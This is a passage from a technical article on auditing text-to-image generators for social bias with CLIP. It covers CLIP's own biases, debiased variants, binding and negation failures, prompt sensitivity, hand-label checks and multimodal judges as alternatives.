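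How much of this applies depends on the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets its prompt embeddings from CLIP alone. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the first FLUX models combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained on text. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 use larger language or vision-language models. Google and OpenAI usually do not disclose which text encoders their commercial generators use. A generator without CLIP's text encoder may still have learned from data that CLIP filtered. Other models trained on the web can also pick up similar stereotypes.

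Research on fairer generators still often uses the older models. Kim, Kim and Baik, for example, use CLIP to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 towards more balanced output, then use it again in two of their image-quality measures. They reduce the overlap by adding measures based on DINOv2 and Inception. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) trains a generator with a reward based on CLIP's demographic labels, then checks the result with the FairFace classifier and a vision-language model that played no part in the training. On images where all three agreed about the labels, the fairness score for five racial groups still rose from 0.284 to 0.695. The generator therefore didn't just learn to exploit CLIP's mistakes, although the three could share some errors that only people would notice.

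### When a constant bias cancels

Using CLIP on both real and generated images removes some of its social bias. Suppose CLIP adds a fixed amount $b_g$ to the score of everyone in group $g$, and the group's share is $p_g$ in the real images and $q_g$ in the generated ones. The error in the difference between the two mean scores is then

$$
\sum_g (q_g-p_g)\,b_g
$$

The error is zero if the two sets have the same mix of groups, or if $b_g$ is the same for every group. Suppose women score 0.5 points higher than men for "smiling" when both smile equally. If women make up half the people in the photographs but only 20 percent in the generated images, the mean smile score falls by 0.15 even if the generated people smile as much as the photographed ones. An auditor might then report that the generated images show too few women and too little smiling, when only the first is true.

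To avoid this, the auditor can compare generated images of women with photographs of women, do the same for men, and then average the two differences, weighting each by that group's share of the photographs. The constants cancel within each group. This method requires group labels, which need the correction for labelling errors if CLIP supplies them too.

Comparing women with men inside the generated set doesn't cancel CLIP's bias, so the extra 0.5 points it gives women would look like a stereotype of smiling women. To correct for this, the auditor can subtract the same gap measured in the photographs. If women score 0.8 points higher than men in the generated images and 0.6 points higher in the photographs, a bias that is the same in both sets can't explain the remaining 0.2 points.

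All of this assumes that CLIP's bias is the same in both sets. The weaker effects in SocialCounterfactuals suggest that the bias depends on what else the picture shows. If the photographs are cropped faces and the generated images show people at work, CLIP may rely on stereotypes more for the photographs, and the bias won't cancel out. Cropping both sets the same way should help.

An auditor can estimate the bias beforehand on labelled photographs, but needs many of them. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a check with 50 FairFace photographs per group. The scores for "beard" differed clearly between men and women, as they should, and the scores for "person" didn't differ significantly between Latino and Caucasian people. However, with so few photographs, the test could detect only a fairly large difference. To measure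 a gap between two groups to within about 0.1 standard deviations, an auditor needs roughly 800 photographs of each.

### Debiased versions of CLIP

Several researchers have tried to remove the bias from CLIP itself. They often measure success by MaxSkew, which *From Global to Local* (2025) explains as follows. A program ranks face photographs by their similarity to a neutral phrase and takes the top $k$. If group $a$ makes up a share $f_a$ of these and $f'_a$ of the whole collection, then

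$$
\text{MaxSkew}=\max_a\,\ln\frac{f_a}{f'_a}
$$

A value of 0 means every group appears in proportion. A value of 0.218 means the most favoured group's share is 24 percent higher than it should be.

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli compared three methods. CLIP-clip deletes the embedding entries that reveal most about gender. Biased-prompts removes a direction, calculated from pairs of prompts, from the text embeddings. Their own method trains an extra module to remove the bias from images and text together. The table gives results for gender with one CLIP encoder. The methods that needed training photographs used FairFace. None of the methods was trained on FACET, which contains full-body photographs.

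| Version | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, FACET | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.478 | 68.0% |
| Biased-prompts | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1% |
| Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.1% |

The best debiasing method removed nearly two thirds of the measured bias on FairFace but only 7 percent of it on FACET, whose photographs are more like the scenes that text-to-image generators produce. Biased-prompts increased the measured age bias on FairFace, raising MaxSkew from 0.657 to 0.777. With another encoder, CLIP-clip trained on a different face collection raised MaxSkew for gender from 0.138 to 0.253. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025), which studied medical images, found that fine-tuning CLIP didn't always improve the fairness measures and that the results varied considerably with the random seed.

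Debiasing methods remove gender information from CLIP's embeddings so that "male dancer" and "female dancer" are treated alike, but an auditor needs that information to estimate how many women the images show. A debiased CLIP may be suitable for scoring smiles or occupations, but the gender labels should come from the original CLIP or a separate classifier.

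## What CLIP fails to see and how to check its labels

Many of CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to social groups. If a picture shows a woman next to a man with glasses, CLIP may give it a high score for "a woman with glasses" because the picture contains both a woman and glasses. CLIP also handles some attributes, such as hair colour, better than others, such as the number of people. An auditor who knows these weaknesses can rephrase an attribute, measure it another way or leave it out.

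### Which attribute belongs to whom

"Binding" means matching a property to the right object. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested it with 28,748 cases from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labeled objects and their properties. In each case, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and one with the properties swapped. It was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Another model, BLIP, scored 88 percent, so the photographs contained enough information to do better.

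Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that training does little to teach a model how the things in a picture fit together, because the model can usually pick the right caption from a batch by checking which things the picture contains. When the researchers shuffled the words of the captions in two standard search tests, most models found the right image almost as often as before.

Portraits of one person avoid much of the problem, because any beard in the image must belong to that person. But if every image shows a man and a woman, exactly one of whom wears glasses, a generator that always puts the glasses on the man could get almost the same scores for "man", "woman" and "glasses" as one that always puts them on the woman. PaD compares those separate scores, so it could miss the difference completely.

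The image embeddings contain more than these tests suggest. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. CLIP picked the correct caption over the swapped one 56 percent of the time, little better than chance. But a linear classifier trained only on the image embeddings could name the colour of a given shape, out of eight possible colours, with 96 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to around 60 percent in crowded scenes.

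CLIP therefore loses much of this information when it compares an image with a text. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix $A$ to adjust the text embedding $t$ before the comparison, which made the score $x\cdot At$. This raised accuracy on the coloured shapes from 58 to 95 percent, but only from 63 to 69 percent on the Visual Genome test. An auditor who needs to know who is wearing the glasses would probably do better to label some images and train a classifier on their embeddings.

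Newer encoders have improved, but they still make binding errors. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tested 20 CLIP and SigLIP models on generated pictures of objects in given colours and positions. The SigLIP models did better, but every model made binding errors. Realistic backgrounds helped the models judge positions but made it harder to match colours to objects. In *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), one SigLIP model averaged 66.8 percent over six tests of attribute binding, with scores from 46.4 to 86.7 percent.

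Long captions also cause errors. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay et al., 2026) tested seven models, including SigLIP 2. It compared full captions, such as one describing a dark brown sofa in a living room, with short captions that each covered one part of the full one. The models had to reject the same wrong details in both cases, such as a chair in place of the sofa. They did better with the short captions, but this improvement explained only part of their difficulty with complex captions. They also recognised attributes less reliably when a caption named more of them, while extra objects and relations mostly helped. An auditor should therefore put one attribute in each caption and say whose it is, as in "a woman with glasses".

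Generators make binding errors too, so these may be worth measuring in an audit. Sbrolli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for 100,000 realistic scenes with two coloured objects. About 80 percent of the pictures had the right objects in the right number, but only 36 percent also had the right colours. They checked the pictures with an object detector and a multimodal model that answered questions such as "What color is the monitor?", which works better for this purpose than a CLIP score.

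### Negation

CLIP largely ignores words such as "no" and "without". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested whether models could pick the one true caption out of four for an image. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 percent of the time when the true caption named something in the picture, but only 3 percent of the time when the true caption described something as absent. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

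CLIP did so badly because the wrong options included captions that denied something visible. For a picture of a dog, it often chose captions like "This image does not include a dog", which contains the word "dog". Similarly, "a person without glasses" may score highest on images of people who wear glasses. An auditor who used that phrase alone to count people without glasses could end up counting people with glasses instead.

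Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did SigLIP. Training on millions of captions with negation helped, but *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved. The paired prompts in RA-CLIPScore are less affected, because "with" and "without" only need to differ in roughly the right direction. Positive terms for the absence of something, such as "clean-shaven", are safer where English has them.

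### Counting, small details and writing

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of images that clearly differ but have almost the same CLIP embedding. They selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which was trained without text. They then wrote simple questions about the differences, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7 percent correctly.

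The differences fell into nine types. For each type, Tong and colleagues wrote a short description of each image in 15 pairs, and counted a pair as correct only if the model matched both descriptions. Guessing each match independently would get 25 percent of pairs right on average. The table shows the results for OpenAI's large CLIP model and a SigLIP model, with examples of attributes that an audit might include.

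| Type of difference | Example in an audit | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and appearance | Hair colour | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| State and condition | Eyes open or closed | 20.0% | 53.3% |
| Quantity and count | Number of people | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Structure | Shape of a collar | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Presence of a specific feature | Earrings | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Position and context | Who stands in front | 13.3% | 20.0% |
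| Orientation | Direction of the face | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Viewpoint | Seen from above or below | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| Writing | Words on a uniform | 6.7% | 20.0% |

The researchers chose pairs that CLIP could hardly tell apart, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary pictures. They chose the pairs using the same CLIP model that appears in the table, which puts it at a disadvantage against SigLIP. With 15 pairs per type, each pair counts for 6.7 points, so the exact order of the types means little. But none of the ten models tested, the largest of which had five billion parameters, got more than 40 percent on counting or 27 percent on writing. An auditor shouldn't rely on CLIP for either without checking.

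Two embeddings with a cosine of 0.95 may still retain the detail. If they have length 1, they are $\sqrt{2-2\times0.95}=0.32$ apart, while the scores of images with and without an attribute often differ by only a few hundredths. A classifier trained on labelled images may detect a difference that a text prompt misses, as it did with the coloured shapes.

CLIP also has trouble with small objects because many versions shrink every image to 224 pixels a side. An earring 20 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel portrait becomes about 4 pixels wide. Cropping to the head first preserves more of its detail. However, a version of OpenAI's model that takes 336-pixel images averaged only 20.0 percent on the nine types, compared with 19.3 percent for the 224-pixel version, so image size can't be the main cause of the low scores.

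An object detector is better than CLIP for counting people, and text-recognition software can read a name badge. Writing in a picture might also affect other scores, for instance if CLIP responds to the word "nurse" on a sign rather than to the person holding it. The auditor can check for this by covering the writing in a few pictures and scoring them again.

### Prompt wording, encoder and language

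A small change in wording can greatly change how many images get a label. Suppose an auditor compares each image with "a person with a beard" and "a clean-shaven person", and subtracts the second cosine similarity from the first. If the differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, CLIP labels half the people as bearded. If a new wording lowers every difference by 0.01, that share falls to 31 percent. The effect would be much smaller if the differences formed two separate clusters with few images near zero.

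In the best-documented test of prompt wording, Lu and colleagues tried four versions, and all of them ranked the same attribute first. The test was easy, though, because it used the two sets in which the glasses moved from men to women, and glasses stood out so strongly there that almost any sensible prompt would have found them. The rankings of attribute pairs agreed somewhat better than those of single attributes (coefficients of 0.62 and 0.45).

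The choice of encoder also matters, as Kim and colleagues found with face generators. Even two versions of the same model can perform differently. In Tong and colleagues' test, OpenAI's model got 8 of the 15 colour pairs right with 224-pixel images but only 3 with 336-pixel images. Some of this difference may be chance, but an auditor should still report the exact version. A high ImageNet score isn't enough reason to choose an encoder, because classifying the main object in a photograph is a different task from spotting an earring.

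All the tests above used English prompts. The text encoder learns what a phrase means from the captions that contain it, so accuracy can be lower in a language with few captions in the training data. Translation can also change a prompt's meaning. The German word "Arzt" is the masculine form of "doctor", so a German prompt that uses it already suggests a man, even if it looks neutral. An auditor can still use English phrases to score images generated from German prompts, which keeps the scoring method the same. An auditor who scores with German phrases needs to measure CLIP's accuracy again with those phrases.

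### Checking labels by hand

The best check is to have people label a random sample of the audit's own images, from both the generated set and the reference set. The labellers shouldn't see CLIP's label or know which set an image comes from, because either could influence them. They need a "can't tell" option, and at least two people should label each image so that the auditor can report how often they agree.

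Sampling separately from the images that CLIP labels as having the attribute and from the rest makes better use of the labels. Let $s$ be the share of all images that CLIP labels as bearded. If a share $a$ of the sampled "bearded" images really show a beard, and a share $b$ of the other sampled images do too, the estimated true share is

$$
p=s\,a+(1-s)\,b
$$

Suppose CLIP labels 20 percent of a large set of images as bearded. People check 100 of these images and find beards in 90, then check 100 of the rest and find beards in 5. The estimated share of images with beards is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, or 22 percent, with an interval of about ±3.6 points. Labelling 200 randomly chosen images without CLIP would give ±5.7 points. The method doesn't assume that CLIP is as accurate on this set as on another.

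The auditor should also report separately how often CLIP misses the attribute and how often it detects the attribute when it is absent, for each group and for both sets of images. This takes more labels than a single accuracy figure. If CLIP detects 90 percent of the beards in photographs and 80 percent of those in generated images, the auditor needs about 200 bearded people from each set to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 30 percent of the people have beards, the auditor would need to label about 670 randomly chosen images from each set.

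The auditor can repeat the audit with, for example, three prompt wordings and two encoders, all chosen in advance, and report the range of the six results. If the generated images show fewer beards in all six, the finding doesn't depend on one wording or encoder. It could still be wrong, because encoders trained on similar web data can share the same mistakes.

An auditor can judge the size of a difference by comparing it with the differences for neutral control attributes. A control can be something that hand labels show to be equally common in both sets, or something absent from both, such as a giraffe in a collection of portraits. With ten controls, the auditor can check whether the difference for beards is larger than the difference for any control. If it isn't, the beard result needs other support, such as hand labels.

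### Face classifiers and multimodal models

For gender, race and age, an auditor can use a classifier trained on labelled faces instead of CLIP. In the test by Sambandham and Schön, the FairFace classifier labelled race more accurately than CLIP did. But such a classifier needs a visible face and covers only the attributes in its training labels, so it can't identify whether someone is using a wheelchair.

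In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) reject face classifiers for another reason. In a crowded picture, the classifiers can confuse the main person with people in the background. For their benchmark of 47,040 prompts, the researchers fine-tuned InternVL, a small multimodal model that answers questions about an image, on 195,028 FairFace photographs. To compare it with other models, they had ten trained annotators label the main person in each of 1,000 generated images. The table shows how often each model was right.

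| Model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V 2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 100.0% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100.0% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

CLIP was the least accurate on sex and race. On age, it was barely better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three age groups. The ordinary InternVL, a multimodal model, labelled race only three points more accurately than CLIP, so most of the improvement on race came from training on labelled faces.

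CLIP's 87.2 percent accuracy for sex is much lower than the 97 to 100 percent that earlier tests found. Those tests used close-up or cropped faces, which are easier to classify, and differences in the prompts or the version of CLIP may also have contributed. If CLIP is right for 87.2 percent of both women and men, a set with 10 percent women will appear to have 20 percent. An auditor therefore can't take CLIP's accuracy from a published table, even for an attribute as simple as this one.

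The fine-tuned model's strong results cover only white, Black, East Asian and South Asian people. Luo and colleagues left out Hispanic people because their appearance varies too much to identify them reliably by sight. The test also had no category for Middle Eastern people, another group that the FairFace classifier often mislabelled. That classifier and the fine-tuned model were both trained on FairFace's labels, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

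General multimodal models can label almost anything an auditor can describe. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) examined 8,000 generated images of objects such as cars and laptops, made with prompts such as "car for women". GPT-4o proposed attributes that varied across sample images, such as a car's body type, and then labelled every image. Someone not involved in developing the method checked 1,040 of the labels and agreed with 92.3 percent of them. Two other multimodal models gave similar patterns of bias.

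In 26.6 percent of the combinations of generator, object and group, all 20 images got the same label for an attribute. Random labelling errors probably didn't cause this. At an error rate of 7.7 percent, 20 images that truly shared a value would all get the right label only 20 percent of the time, so random errors would make many uniform sets look varied. But a systematic error, such as CLIP labelling every clock "modern", could give all 20 images the same label.

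Multimodal models can also judge more complicated questions. Dai and colleagues asked twelve people to rate how stereotypical the images for 100 scenes were. Ratings from two multimodal judges correlated with the average human rating at 0.76 and 0.78, while the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.65. The models' figures are probably higher because averaging twelve people's ratings removes much of their individual variation, so they don't show that the models are better judges than people.

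Judges can largely agree on which images are more stereotypical and still give different percentages. For images from neutral prompts, one judge found the stereotype in 52.5 percent and another in 37.0 percent. They gave opposite answers for only 0.8 percent of the images, and mostly disagreed about whether an image showed either attribute clearly enough to tell. The finding that stereotypes were far more common than their opposites is therefore reliable, but an auditor who used one judge would have reported a percentage that depended heavily on how clear an attribute had to be for that judge to count it.

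For some attributes, changing the judge doesn't help. Dai and colleagues found that images rarely showed socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation or nationality clearly, even when the prompt named the attribute. For these four, both judges labeled more than 70 percent of the images from neutral prompts "neither". An audit shouldn't treat a low measured rate for such an attribute as a sign that the generator is free of the stereotype.

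The alternatives can share CLIP's blind spots. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 multimodal models on 7,379 questions with negation and found that they did much worse than on the original questions. Newer models may have improved, but an auditor can easily avoid negation by asking "Is this person wearing glasses?" Tong and colleagues found that two models built on CLIP's image encoder tended to fail on the same types of difference as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7, so an auditor should check CLIP's labels with a model that uses a different image encoder.

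### The case for CLIP

Lu and colleagues argue that CLIP has practical advantages over multimodal models. The version they used has 150 million parameters, while five question-answering methods range from 362 million to 7.8 billion. CLIP always gives the same image the same score, and it can show which part of the image raised that score. A graded score also suits attributes such as hair length, where a yes-or-no answer discards information.

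CLIP's reproducibility is an advantage over commercial models, which a company can change or withdraw. The advantage is smaller over multimodal models with downloadable weights, such as InternVL, which can also give repeatable answers if the auditor fixes the version and settings. Reproducible scores can still be wrong, because CLIP will repeat any error it makes, such as missing a beard in a dark photograph.

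Multimodal models can also give graded scores. Sambandham and Schön asked three question-answering models whether the person in an image had a given job and averaged the probability that each assigned to "yes". They avoided CLIP because their image generators used its text encoder, so the test would have been circular. But the scores aren't true probabilities. Ordinary generated pictures for prompts such as "nurse" and "mechanic" averaged only 0.57 to 0.69, which doesn't mean that 31% to 43% of them showed the wrong job.

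The strongest argument for CLIP is its low cost when there are many images and attributes. An auditor with 50,000 images in each set can score them all with CLIP, run a multimodal model on a random few thousand, and have people label a few hundred, plus more where the two models disagree. For 100 images from each of 50 occupations, the saving is small, and a multimodal model that has passed a check against human labels is usually the better choice.
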